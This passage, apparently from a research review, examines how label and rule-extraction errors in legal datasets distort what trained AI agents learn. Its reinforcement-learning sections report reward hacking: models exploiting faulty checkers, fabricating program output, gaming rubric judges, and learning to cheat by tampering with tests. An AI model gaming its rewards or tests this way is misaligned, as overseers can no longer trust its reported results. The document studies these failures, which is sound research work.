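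All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine presented in the paper as the alternative and is piloting it in UK immigration cases. The engine scored 100% on these tests, but they measured its agreement with rules that people had already written for it. The researchers acknowledge this and concede that turning legislation into faithful rules is the harder problem. The company has also published the cases and the test software. In a broader test on nine public legal tasks, a model wrote the engine's rules from short task descriptions, and the researchers could refine them on separate practice cases. The engine, with a model extracting the facts, was right on 94.8% of 949 cases, modestly better than the 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The task descriptions were much shorter than most statutes.

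The two kinds of failure need different repairs in training data. If the record is missing the exemption for experienced pilots, neither a better model nor a rule engine can apply it. If the record has all four lines and the label is still wrong, the extraction was fine and the scenario only needs a new label. You can't tell from the scenario and its label which failure occurred, so a pipeline needs to keep the extracted rule and the source passage with each scenario.

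### How far people agree

People also produce different rules from the same law. When 52 programmers automated speed limits, their rules differed, even though speed limits have hardly any exceptions.

Two experiments used a harder text, the Australian Copyright Act. In the earlier one, three legally trained coders converted sections of the Act into formal logic. They had to define basic terms, such as "the work is literary", and then combine them into if-then rules. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), two groups of four law students in Dhaka did the same exercise with a more detailed method. Each figure below shows how much the coders' or groups' work overlapped.

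| Coders | Sections | Same terms | Same rules | Same rules after researchers reconciled the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, working alone | Exceptions to copyright | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on key terms | Copyright and infringement | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups, working alone | Exceptions to copyright | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups, with researchers monitoring | Copyright and infringement | 89% | 87% | 97% |

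The 2025 paper credits its method and the monitoring for the improvement. But in both experiments, people encoded the exceptions without help and the main rules with it, so the table cannot separate the effect of the help from the difficulty of exceptions. Close monitoring may also have steered both groups toward the answers the researchers expected. Independent work is the better comparison for a model working alone, and there the two groups matched on only 38% of the rules even when differences in wording didn't count. (The students were not native English speakers, and some misunderstood the Act.)

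Some of the differences were harmless. One section of the Act gives an exclusive right over works "other than a computer program". One coder in the earlier experiment wrote a single rule with the condition that the work is not a computer program, while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception that overrides it. Both are valid, but an exact comparison counts them as different. Other differences changed the meaning. The Act lists matters to which regard "shall be had" when deciding whether a use is fair, and one of the three coders recorded them as plain facts instead of obligations.

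The people who write such code may not notice these errors. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues attribute flawed legal software partly to the divide between law and computer science. Most of the law and computer science students in their experiment were confident in their literal encodings and thought others could use the code for legal advice.

This human baseline makes the low similarity scores in Policy→Tests look less damning. If two groups of trained people match on 38% of rules, a model that scores 0.43 on conditions may simply have divided the text differently from the annotators. The two figures use different measures, though, so they don't show that the model is as good as the students. The baseline also helps explain why the expert in *BMMS* was much more satisfied, since it is easier to accept someone else's rule as a fair statement of a passage than to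 write the same rule independently.

Disagreement over how to encode a clause is not a reason to omit it. The two coders put "other than a computer program" in different places, but both versions give the right answer to a question about a computer program, while a record without those words gives the wrong answer.

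## Errors that lean in one direction

Dropping a rule's exceptions usually makes it stricter, and an annotator model that treats accusations as findings makes defendants look guiltier. All five wrong labels in the M&T record were negative. Because mistakes like these lean in one direction, they don't cancel out in a large dataset.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose courts judged 1,000 actions and found 300 of them wrong. Two annotator models label the actions, and each makes 100 mistakes.

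| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions labelled acceptable | 50 | 0 |
| Acceptable actions labelled wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of actions labelled wrong | 30% | 40% |

Model A's mistakes cancel out, so its total is right even though some of its labels are incorrect. Model B's error is systematic, meaning that it shifts labels in a consistent direction. Model B would still mark 40% of actions as wrong if it labelled a million of them instead of a thousand.

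A correct total doesn't prove that the errors are random. If Model A's 50 false accusations all fell on companies and its 50 missed violations all fell on individuals, the total would still be 30%, but companies would look worse than they are. Those errors would be systematic too, because they depend on the kind of case.

Random mistakes can also shift a total. A model with a 10% chance of getting any label wrong would mislabel about 70 of the 700 acceptable actions and 30 of the 300 wrong ones, so it would mark about 340 actions as wrong instead of 300. Because the error rate is the same everywhere, anyone who knows it can correct the total. Correcting a systematic error first requires finding out which cases it affects.

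In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead divide errors by severity and source. Their method is for ordered labels, and they tested it on educational data. If the labels were for legal force, reading "must" as "should" would be a near miss, and reading it as "may" would be a more serious misunderstanding. The method then uses people's mistakes to estimate how many of the model's mistakes come from the difficulty of the task. If people make near misses on 10% of items and the model on 15%, the method attributes 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, of the model's near misses to the task and the rest to the model. This is only a rough convention, because even if people and the model made exactly the same mistakes, the method would attribute half of them to the model.

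Xu and colleagues call errors that come from the task "systematic" and those that come from the model "random", although a model's errors can be consistent. Their method also doesn't measure the direction of errors, so a model that always turns "should" into "must" gets the same score as one that errs equally often in both directions.

### Which disputes reach a court

Even perfectly labelled opinions can give a distorted picture of conduct, because most disputes never produce an opinion. In 1984, the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein explained which disputes go to trial. Suppose a supplier sues a builder for $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides a combined $40,000 more than a settlement. If both think the supplier has about a 90% chance of winning, they can save the $40,000 by settling for around $90,000. But if the supplier puts its chance of winning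 at 80% and the builder puts the supplier's chance at 30%, the supplier expects to get $80,000 and the builder expects to pay $30,000. That $50,000 gap is larger than the $40,000 they would save by settling, so they go to trial.

The two sides are most likely to disagree widely about who will win when a case is close to the legal line, because a small misjudgment of the facts then changes the predicted result. Clear cases therefore tend to settle. Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides have the same amount at stake and predict outcomes fairly well, plaintiffs should win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard is.

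In a hypothetical set of 1,000 business gifts, 900 are harmless, 80 are plainly corrupt and 20 are doubtful. Courts would condemn half of the doubtful ones. Nobody sues over the harmless gifts, and the people behind the corrupt ones settle. If all the doubtful gifts reach judgment, the resulting records are all labelled correctly, but half of them are negative, although only 9% of the 1,000 gifts were wrong.

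Other scholars have challenged the 50% prediction. Theodore Eisenberg found in 1990 that plaintiffs' success rates in US federal courts varied widely between types of case. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any success rate is possible when one side knows more than the other. In 2014, Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued that selection is usually only partial, so a change in the law that favours plaintiffs should still raise their success rate. These objections concern how selection works, and none implies that litigated disputes are typical. The theory also can't predict what share of a dataset's labels will be negative, because it is about trials, while a collection of opinions includes many rulings made before trial, like the one in the M&T case.

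Filters then remove more cases. Meta's screening prompt excludes affirmances with no analysis, which is sensible because they contain little to extract, but this can distort the share of reversals. If appeal courts uphold 80 of 100 decisions and reverse 20, and give no analysis in 50 of the 80, dropping those 50 raises the share of reversals from 20% to 40%. The dropped appeals are probably also the easy ones, so this filter would skew the data in the same direction as settlement does.

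This is an advantage for some purposes, since close cases show where the legal line is. The danger is treating the share of negative labels as a measure of how often people behave badly. The data also barely covers easy cases, which make up most of an agent's daily work.

### The annotator model's own values

When a passage is open to interpretation, an annotator model could read its own view into it. *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024), an early test of such views, used 17 Italian Constitutional Court rulings on subjects such as assisted reproduction, same-sex parents and end-of-life care. GPT-4 extracted the arguments of the applicant (who challenges a law), the State (which usually defends it) and the Court. It then gave its own position on each case, and the study measured how far its arguments were from those of the applicant, the State and the Court, with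 higher numbers meaning less similar.

Over five runs with the full case descriptions, GPT-4's average distance was 0.20 to 0.29 from the applicants, 0.39 to 0.43 from the Court and 0.65 to 0.69 from the State. Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 leaned toward progressive readings of the constitution and often overlooked competing values. Its closeness to the applicants may have come partly from the descriptions, because even the shortened version, which they wrote to remove the parties' opinions, contained the constitutional question as the challenger had put it.

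They also scored the extraction, and GPT-4 did well. It missed an article or two of the constitution in a few rulings, invented a plausible argument in two, and completely misrepresented the applicant in one. These errors are too few to show whether GPT-4's own views affected what it extracted. The misrepresented applicant was on the side GPT-4 usually agreed with, so that error isn't an obvious sign of favouritism.

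Models also appeal to a narrower set of values than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 dilemmas posted on a Reddit forum and 51,776 judgments from its users. They asked ten models to judge the same dilemmas and give reasons, then sorted the values mentioned into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models' verdicts matched people's well when people agreed with each other, but much less well when people were divided.

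This study measures how models judge, not how they report someone else's judgment. If the same habit carried over to extraction, it would do the most damage in a data field that records the principle behind a decision. A model might write "autonomy" for rulings that judges had based on honesty, loyalty or the protection of children. The recorded verdicts would still be correct, but the rulings would look more alike than they are.

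Labeling political text is closer to extraction, because the annotator has to report what a passage expresses. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) examines how models label a text's attitude toward a politician. The labels were biased according to the politician's alignment, most consistently against the far right. Larger models had stronger biases that varied less between languages, so replacing a small annotator model with a larger one may not make the labels more neutral.

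None of these studies measures political lean in labels for court decisions or policies. The liberal and conservative labels in *Lawma* would allow a direct test. Counting how often the specialized model mislabeled liberal decisions as conservative, and how often it did the reverse, would show whether it leaned, which its accuracy score cannot show. Without such a count, the claim that a model's values affect its legal labels is only an inference.

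### Remembering a case instead of reading it

A model's training data may cover a famous case, including what happened after the opinion the model is labeling. Suppose the opinion only lets a lawsuit go ahead, but the training data also includes the company's loss two years later. The model might then label the conduct "negative", which would be true but not supported by the opinion.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested this kind of error with 995 celebrities instead of court cases. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the celebrities' names. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, such as by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out the person's job, age and country. The models had to use only the text and answer "cannot determine" if it didn't settle the question.

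All three models recognized at least 93% of the celebrities' names, but none gave a remembered answer when the text contradicted it. When the text left out a celebrity's job, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled it in from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the job 17.0% of the time, the age 14.9% and the country 6.8%. It classed Sheryl Crow as an entertainer from a text stating only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Of its 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the celebrity, so nearly all of them would have passed a check against an encyclopedia.

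The instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of remembered jobs rose to 25.7% when Wang and Song told it that they would remove inaccurate annotators from the project, and to 29.3% when they offered a bonus for every specific answer. A legal pipeline that rejects records with empty fields might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested that.

For court opinions, the best evidence comes from CaseHOLD, a set of passages in which a US court cites an earlier case and describes its holding. The test hides the holding, and a model has to pick it from five options. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, replaced the case names and citations with fictitious ones so that a model could not recognize the case by name. GPT-4o's F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

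Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the test with ten models on 406 passages and added a version that showed only the citation. From the citation alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had clearly memorized many of the cases. Yet when the models saw the full passage, fictitious names lowered their accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so they mostly didn't need to recall the case.

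This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a lean in passages that cite famous cases. If 5% of the passages cited one and fictitious names lowered a model's score on those by 40 points, its average would fall by only two points, well within Demir's range. The CaseHOLD passages also usually contain enough clues to identify the holding, so they resemble the celebrity texts that stated the person's job. Opinions that leave a question undecided are more like the texts that didn't state the job, where one model did rely on memory.

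#### Answering when the right answer is missing

Models can also fill a gap without remembering anything. In another experiment, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from a different case in 1,670 of 5,314 items and added the option "none of these". Six language models that generate text still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. They rarely made the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six, wrongly chose "none of these" in 4% of the items that contained the correct holding.

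Demir also tested four models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the unaltered items. The text-generating models ran with little or no reasoning and might do better with more. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna's reported confidence in the holdings it wrongly picked averaged 91%, so it would have given little warning of these errors.

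If annotator models behave the same way with verdicts, they will turn "the court did not decide" into "positive" or "negative" more often than the reverse. This would make the law look more settled than it is, as the M&T record did.

### Position and length

A model that neglects the middle of a long opinion could read the accusations at the start and the order at the end but miss most of the reasoning.

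Language models tend to favor certain parts of a court opinion when they summarize it. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, had eight small open models summarize 1,049 Canadian opinions averaging about 4,400 words. All eight drew most heavily on the beginning and end, while experts' summaries followed no fixed pattern. The models also tended to cover the important arguments less well when those arguments came later in the opinion, though this correlation was weak for some models.

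Most errors in the summaries were omissions. The summaries omitted 28% to 56% of the facts in the important arguments and misstated 2% to 6%, depending on the model and the scoring method. They covered the court's conclusions better than the legal issues or the judge's reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman allowed for differences in position. Records with the same bias would keep the verdicts but lose the grounds and limits. However, records should have fewer such omissions because they have a field for each item, while summaries have a word limit. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and current models may do better.

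When a model answers questions from statutes, the position of the relevant provision in the text seems to affect the citations more than the substance of the answers. *NitiBench* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, answered questions using 1.2 million tokens of Thai law. When the relevant provision was deeper in the text, the answers were only slightly less complete and slightly more likely to contradict the correct one, but the model was clearly worse at citing the right law. An extracted rule could therefore be roughly correct but attributed to the wrong provision, which would make it harder to check.

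Length alone has less consistent effects. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compares accuracy on contracts of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86% on the longest third and 80% on the middle third, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83% and 74%. Two other models did five or six points worse on the longest contracts. Each group had only 31 contracts, so these differences may be due to chance. The test also included no contract longer than 6,267 words.

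The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a general test with long documents in several languages, models were least accurate in the middle of a document on questions about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when filling in a missing sentence. A developer therefore can't assume that errors will cluster in the middle of an opinion, and would have to measure where they occur for each field.

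### When accurate labels give wrong answers

Even when labels are very accurate, a small lean in their errors can produce a false conclusion. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 actions by companies and 1,000 by individuals, and 30% of each are wrong. The annotator model's only mistakes are marking 10% of the companies' acceptable actions as wrong. It makes 70 errors in 2,000 labels, an accuracy of 96.5%, but companies appear to act wrongly 37% of the time and individuals 30%. This difference would be significant in a standard statistical test, and a larger dataset would make it look even more certain.

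Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, with several prompts each, for 37 social science labelling tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and again with the models' labels, treating the results from the human labels as correct. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

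The overall error rate measures wrong conclusions, not wrong labels, and gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. GPT-4o's labels showed a false difference in 26% of the cases without one. Where there was a real difference, they failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall rate is therefore (26 + 32 + 4) / 2, or 31%. It was about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels.

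Baumann and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until their F1 matched that of a model's labels. For several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than these artificial ones, which suggests that the model's mistakes were not random. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human annotators agreed more.

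Researchers could also change their results by choosing a different model or prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Similarly, a developer building a training set who keeps changing the prompt until the share of negative labels looks reasonable may be choosing errors that lean toward what they expected.

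The 31% figure is a limited guide to current pipelines. None of the 18 models is newer than 2025, and none of the tasks used court opinions. The figure also depends on the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a tiny change in the labels can turn a right conclusion into a wrong one. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that such a change may mean little. They found the highest error rates near the threshold, but the rates were still substantial well away from it.

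*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) tells researchers to allow for annotation error even when accuracy looks high. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that a study's results depend on which model labelled the data, because different models make different errors. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), model labels made online conversations seem to escalate when people addressed each other as "you". Agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and correcting for the models' measured error rates did not fix it.

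The example of companies and individuals shows why such a correction can fail. Across both groups, the model marks 5% of acceptable actions as wrong. Correcting both groups by that average lowers the measured share of wrong conduct from 37% to 34% for companies and from 30% to 26% for individuals. Companies still look worse than they are, individuals now look better than they are, and the gap between them is as large as before.

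## How label errors change what an agent learns

An agent trained on flawed records of verdicts learns a wrong idea of what it may do and applies it in situations no court has considered, so the errors do more than distort the percentages a researcher would calculate from those records.

Researchers could measure the effect of label errors directly by extracting the same opinions or policies several times, with a different kind of error each time, then training an agent on each version and comparing how the agents behave. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from simple arithmetic, training runs in other fields where researchers planted errors or could measure them, and a few models that learned to predict or write court judgments.

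### How errors move the line

Suppose courts approve an act with probability p. The act might be keeping one client's secret at another client's expense, which courts accept or reject depending on details that the records leave out. The annotator model mislabels disapproval as approval at rate a, and approval as disapproval at rate b.

The agent then sees an approval in two kinds of case. Either the court approved and the model copied the verdict correctly, which has probability p(1 − b), or the court disapproved and the model got it backwards, which has probability (1 − p)a. The share of approvals in the training data is the sum:

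p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If the agent treats an act as acceptable when more than half of the act's labels are approvals, its verdict changes where the formula equals ½. When a + b < 1, this happens at a true approval rate of (½ − a) / (1 − a − b).

| Disapproval recorded as approval (a) | Approval recorded as disapproval (b) | True approval rate the act needs | Apparent approval of an act that courts approve 60% of the time |
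|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 69% | 44% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 31% | 69% |

When the two error rates are equal and below one half, the line stays at 50%, so an act looks more doubtful than it is but remains on the right side of the line. Unequal rates move the line. In the third row, courts approved the act in 60 of 100 cases. The annotator model mislabels 18 of those approvals and wrongly labels 2 of the other 40 cases as approvals. That leaves 44 approvals, so the agent learns that the act is forbidden. At these error rates, the agent makes the same mistake about every act with a true approval rate between 50% and 69%. Close disputes are the most likely to reach judgment, so many acts in a legal dataset may fall in that range.

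These rates are invented, but the direction is plausible, since treating accusations as findings and dropping exceptions from duties both raise b.

An agent that ranks acts against each other is safer than one that holds each act to a fixed line. If two acts have the same error rates, the gap between their approval rates shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b, but the better act still ranks higher. The ranking can fail when the error rates differ. Say courts approve act A 70% of the time, usually under an exception, and act B 60% of the time under a plain rule. If a is 0.05 for both, but b is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, then A appears to have 50.5% approval and B 59%, so the agent will prefer B.

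### Losing every example of an exception

A policy might let employees accept a supplier's gift worth more than $50 only with their manager's written approval. If a pipeline drops the exception for approved gifts, a model could then label 1,000 scenarios as if the policy banned all supplier gifts worth more than $50.

| Scenario | Number | Correct label | Label without the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
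| Gift worth $50 or less | 450 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gift worth more, no approval | 500 | Violation | Violation |
| Gift worth more, written approval | 50 | Allowed | Violation |

The labels are 95% accurate. Across the whole set, a is zero and b is only 10% (50 out of 500). In the last row, however, b is 1, so the formula gives zero approvals whatever the true value of p, and the agent has no record from which to learn that a manager's approval matters. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, 47 or 48 of the 50 exceptions would have kept their correct labels, and the agent could easily have learned the exception from them.

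The agent can fail to learn the exception even when every label is correct. If the description of the situation omits the manager's approval, the agent can't tell which 50 of the 550 expensive gifts are allowed. It learns that accepting an expensive gift is allowed 9% of the time, so it declines them all.

An agent that refuses an approved watch does little harm. Losing an exception to a permission is more worrying, because it makes the agent too permissive. Suppose a policy reads, "Staff may send customer files to contractors, except medical records." Without the last three words, sending medical records to contractors will be labeled as allowed in the training data, and an agent may have a reason to send them.

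### How reinforcement learning finds wrongly rewarded acts

A model that only imitates records tends to repeat their errors about as often as they occur. In reinforcement learning, the agent also tries acts that appear in no record, so something has to score them, such as a reward model trained on the records or a language model that reads the extracted rules. One common method scores several of the agent's answers to the same question. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, whether or not the scores are correct.

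Suppose the agent initially sends medical records in 1% of its tasks. An audit of the scorer at that point would find this mistake in only 1% of tasks. But if sending the whole file finishes jobs faster and never lowers the agent's reward, training makes it more common, and soon the scorer is wrong about most of what the agent does, even though only the agent has changed.

When errors are random, this search finds nothing. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed such errors mathematically and found that the direction of learning depends on the sign of 1 − a − b, the same factor as in the derivation above. The model improves, but more slowly, when this factor is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. They found the same boundary at zero in experiments where a small model learned to write Python programs.

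Unequal error rates moved the line a long way in the legal example. They didn't matter in Rad and colleagues' work because it assumes each program is either right or wrong, and training compares answers to the same question. The rate a adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward, so it cancels out. It does not cancel when an agent compares an act with a fixed alternative. Suppose an approval earns 1, a disapproval earns −1, and declining to act earns 0. The act that courts approve 60% of the time should earn 0.20 on average. With the distorted labels it earns 0.44 − 0.56, or −0.12, so the agent declines.

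#### What happens when the errors have a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted errors in a program that checked arithmetic answers. Their two small models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate checker. Moderate random errors slowed the models' learning but hardly changed their final accuracy.

Errors that the models could trigger did much more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that accuracy stalled, ending at 64.3%, when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python". With an accurate checker, the final figure was 85.6%. The results differed because of the habits that accompanied each word. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum, but the model rewarded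 for "python" learned to write out a program and then make up its output.

It also mattered how often the model already behaved that way. Harmful habits that were rare at the start tended to disappear, while common ones became dominant. So sending the whole file would spread beyond the 1% of tasks with medical records only if it actually helped the agent do its job.

Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and accuracy stalled. When they halved the accepted range by keeping only the answers on one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. This was probably because the errors now leaned in one direction, so the rewards kept pushing the models the same way.

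Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. That works only if the checker still accepts some other correct answer. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in a whole domain, the model gets no useful signal there. The 50 approved gifts are similar, except that an agent rewarded for refusing will also learn to refuse.

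These results all come from arithmetic, with errors that the researchers designed. Models also exploit some natural errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers with certain stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. The models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

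### Whether AI judges follow written criteria

A developer could use rules extracted from a policy as the written principles in Constitutional AI. The model that judges outputs against those principles might then misapply a rule, even if the annotator model extracted it correctly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happens with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question must meet (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions and had another model decide which criteria each answer met. They checked its decisions with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

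| Training judge | Subject | Credit given wrongly, share of all decisions | Credit withheld wrongly | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

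The error rates in the third and fourth columns come from the model's answers before training. The last column covers only criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied, so it shows what the model was learning at that point. One medical judge wrongly gave credit in about one decision in ten before training, but by the end nearly two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

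The judges' mistakes closely resemble extraction errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of them, and in 33% the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, and in 17% the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. If the rule is "disclose the conflict and get the client's consent", an agent trained with such a judge could learn to disclose the conflict and proceed without consent.

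*MetaRubric* (2026) describes the same divergence with GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini as judges. Rewards rose during training, but the answers met fewer of the criteria according to a panel of stronger models. Some judges gave high scores for information that was entirely absent.

A good judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge, training made the model's answers less accurate and less concise, though they satisfied more of the rubric. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so the model included more. Gupta and Joshi report that when judges compared the answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts.

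The kind of error in a rubric also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training on rubrics with reversed criteria lowered a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while training on incomplete rubrics did much less harm. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how different errors in written criteria affect a trained model. It suggests that reversing a criterion does more damage on average than omitting one, though the average reveals little about the cases that depended on the omitted criterion.

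Rubrics are also more specific than most rules. A medical criterion might name the symptom an answer has to mention, whereas a constitution may require honesty. Judges could well misapply broad principles more often, so these error rates don't transfer directly to rules.

### Models trained on court judgments

Three projects have used reinforcement learning on court decisions. They train models to predict, explain or summarize judgments rather than to act lawfully, but they are practical examples of rewards based on legal texts.

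The most informative study is by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*. They collected recent Chinese criminal judgments and, with help from people with legal backgrounds, extracted the facts, the statutory articles, the charge and the sentence. A larger model then wrote an explanation of each case that covered these four steps in order. Smaller models learned to imitate 239,515 of these explanations, then went through reinforcement learning on 9,691 more cases. Three quarters of the reward depended on matching the court's decision, and the rest on including all four steps and keeping them consistent.

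A 7-billion-parameter model's sentencing score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.21 to 0.42 after imitation and to 0.55 after reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the missing one. Their annotator model had seen the court's decision, and with a loose prompt it tended to start from the verdict and work backwards to justify it. They trained one model on these explanations and another on explanations that reasoned forward from the facts, keeping everything else the same. Legal collaborators then changed one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the quantity of drugs, to see whether the model's answer changed as the law required.

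| Explanations in the training data | Sentencing score | Answer changed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the verdict | 0.522 | 60% |
| Reason forward from the facts | 0.551 | 83% |

The first model missed 40% of the changes that should have altered its answer, compared with 17% for the second. A developer who checked only the sentencing scores might not worry, because they are close. Both sets of training data had correct verdicts and differed only in the reasoning, so the experiment shows how much the rest of a record can matter but doesn't test the effect of wrong verdicts.

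By contrast, a companion experiment suggests that accurate rewards can make up for some weakness in the explanations. Five annotator models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the explanations. Sentencing scores ranged from 0.401 to 0.449 after imitation and from 0.532 to 0.558 after reinforcement learning, so the gap roughly halved. The rewards in this project relied on the courts' actual decisions, a safeguard that is missing when a pipeline also uses a model to extract the verdicts.

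The consistency reward also shows how a reasonable design can penalize correct predictions for exceptional cases. Part of it compares the predicted sentence with the usual sentences for that charge. If those average 12 months with a standard deviation of 4, and one offender rightly gets 4 months because of unusual mitigating facts, then predicting 12 gets full marks on this part and predicting the correct 4 gets about 14%. This part is only a sixteenth of the total reward, so the correct prediction probably still gets the higher total. Removing it lowered a smaller model's sentencing score from 0.536 to 0.497, so it helped overall, but its errors all fall on unusual cases.

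The reward also doesn't penalize invented facts. Kang and colleagues print one output for a case in which a man pushed his neighbour, who broke a leg. The model reduced the sentence on the grounds that the man had surrendered and confessed, but the case description mentions neither. The output still got full marks for the article and the charge, and 0.61 for a sentence of 10 months instead of 12.

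Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, trained a system called Judge-R1 to write whole judgments, using 2,004 Chinese cases. Legal correctness made up 60% of its reward and similarity to the real judgment 30%. The last 10% was for "reasoning quality", which the software measured by length and lack of repetition, so a long, varied argument would get full marks on that part even if it was wrong.

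With a 3-billion-parameter model, Judge-R1 found 76% of the statutes the courts cited, up from 61% for a model trained only by imitation. The share of its citations that were right fell from 73% to 69%, and its accuracy on fines fell slightly. Judge-R1 also had a better search system than the imitation model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

In *ReGal* (2025), Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to predict whether the Indian Supreme Court had accepted an appeal. A smaller legal model determined whether each prediction was rewarded. The trained model performed worse than models trained without reinforcement learning. Nigam and colleagues partly blame poorly aligned rewards, but they didn't test the causes separately, and Llama-2 was already an old model.

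### Effects outside the bad records

Errors in one part of the training data can change how a model performs on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a small Llama model trained on mathematics with faulty rewards. Its score on an unrelated test of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

A small share of bad examples can also prepare a model to exploit its rewards later. In another study, six models first imitated worked solutions to a coding task, 1.2% of which involved cheating by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Two of eight models that skipped the imitation stage also learned to cheat, but their performance only stalled.

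This suggests that a low overall error rate in legal records is not enough if the errors include examples of getting approval dishonestly. A record in which the annotator model labels a concealed conflict of interest "positive" because it misread who won might do more damage than one with the wrong filing deadline.

### Reasons the damage may be smaller

Models can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of its answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the score without errors, and with 30% it was within about two. A reversed group teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn, but at 20% the correct groups outnumber the reversed ones four to one.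 The estimates are fairly imprecise, and the loss at 20% could be as large as three points.

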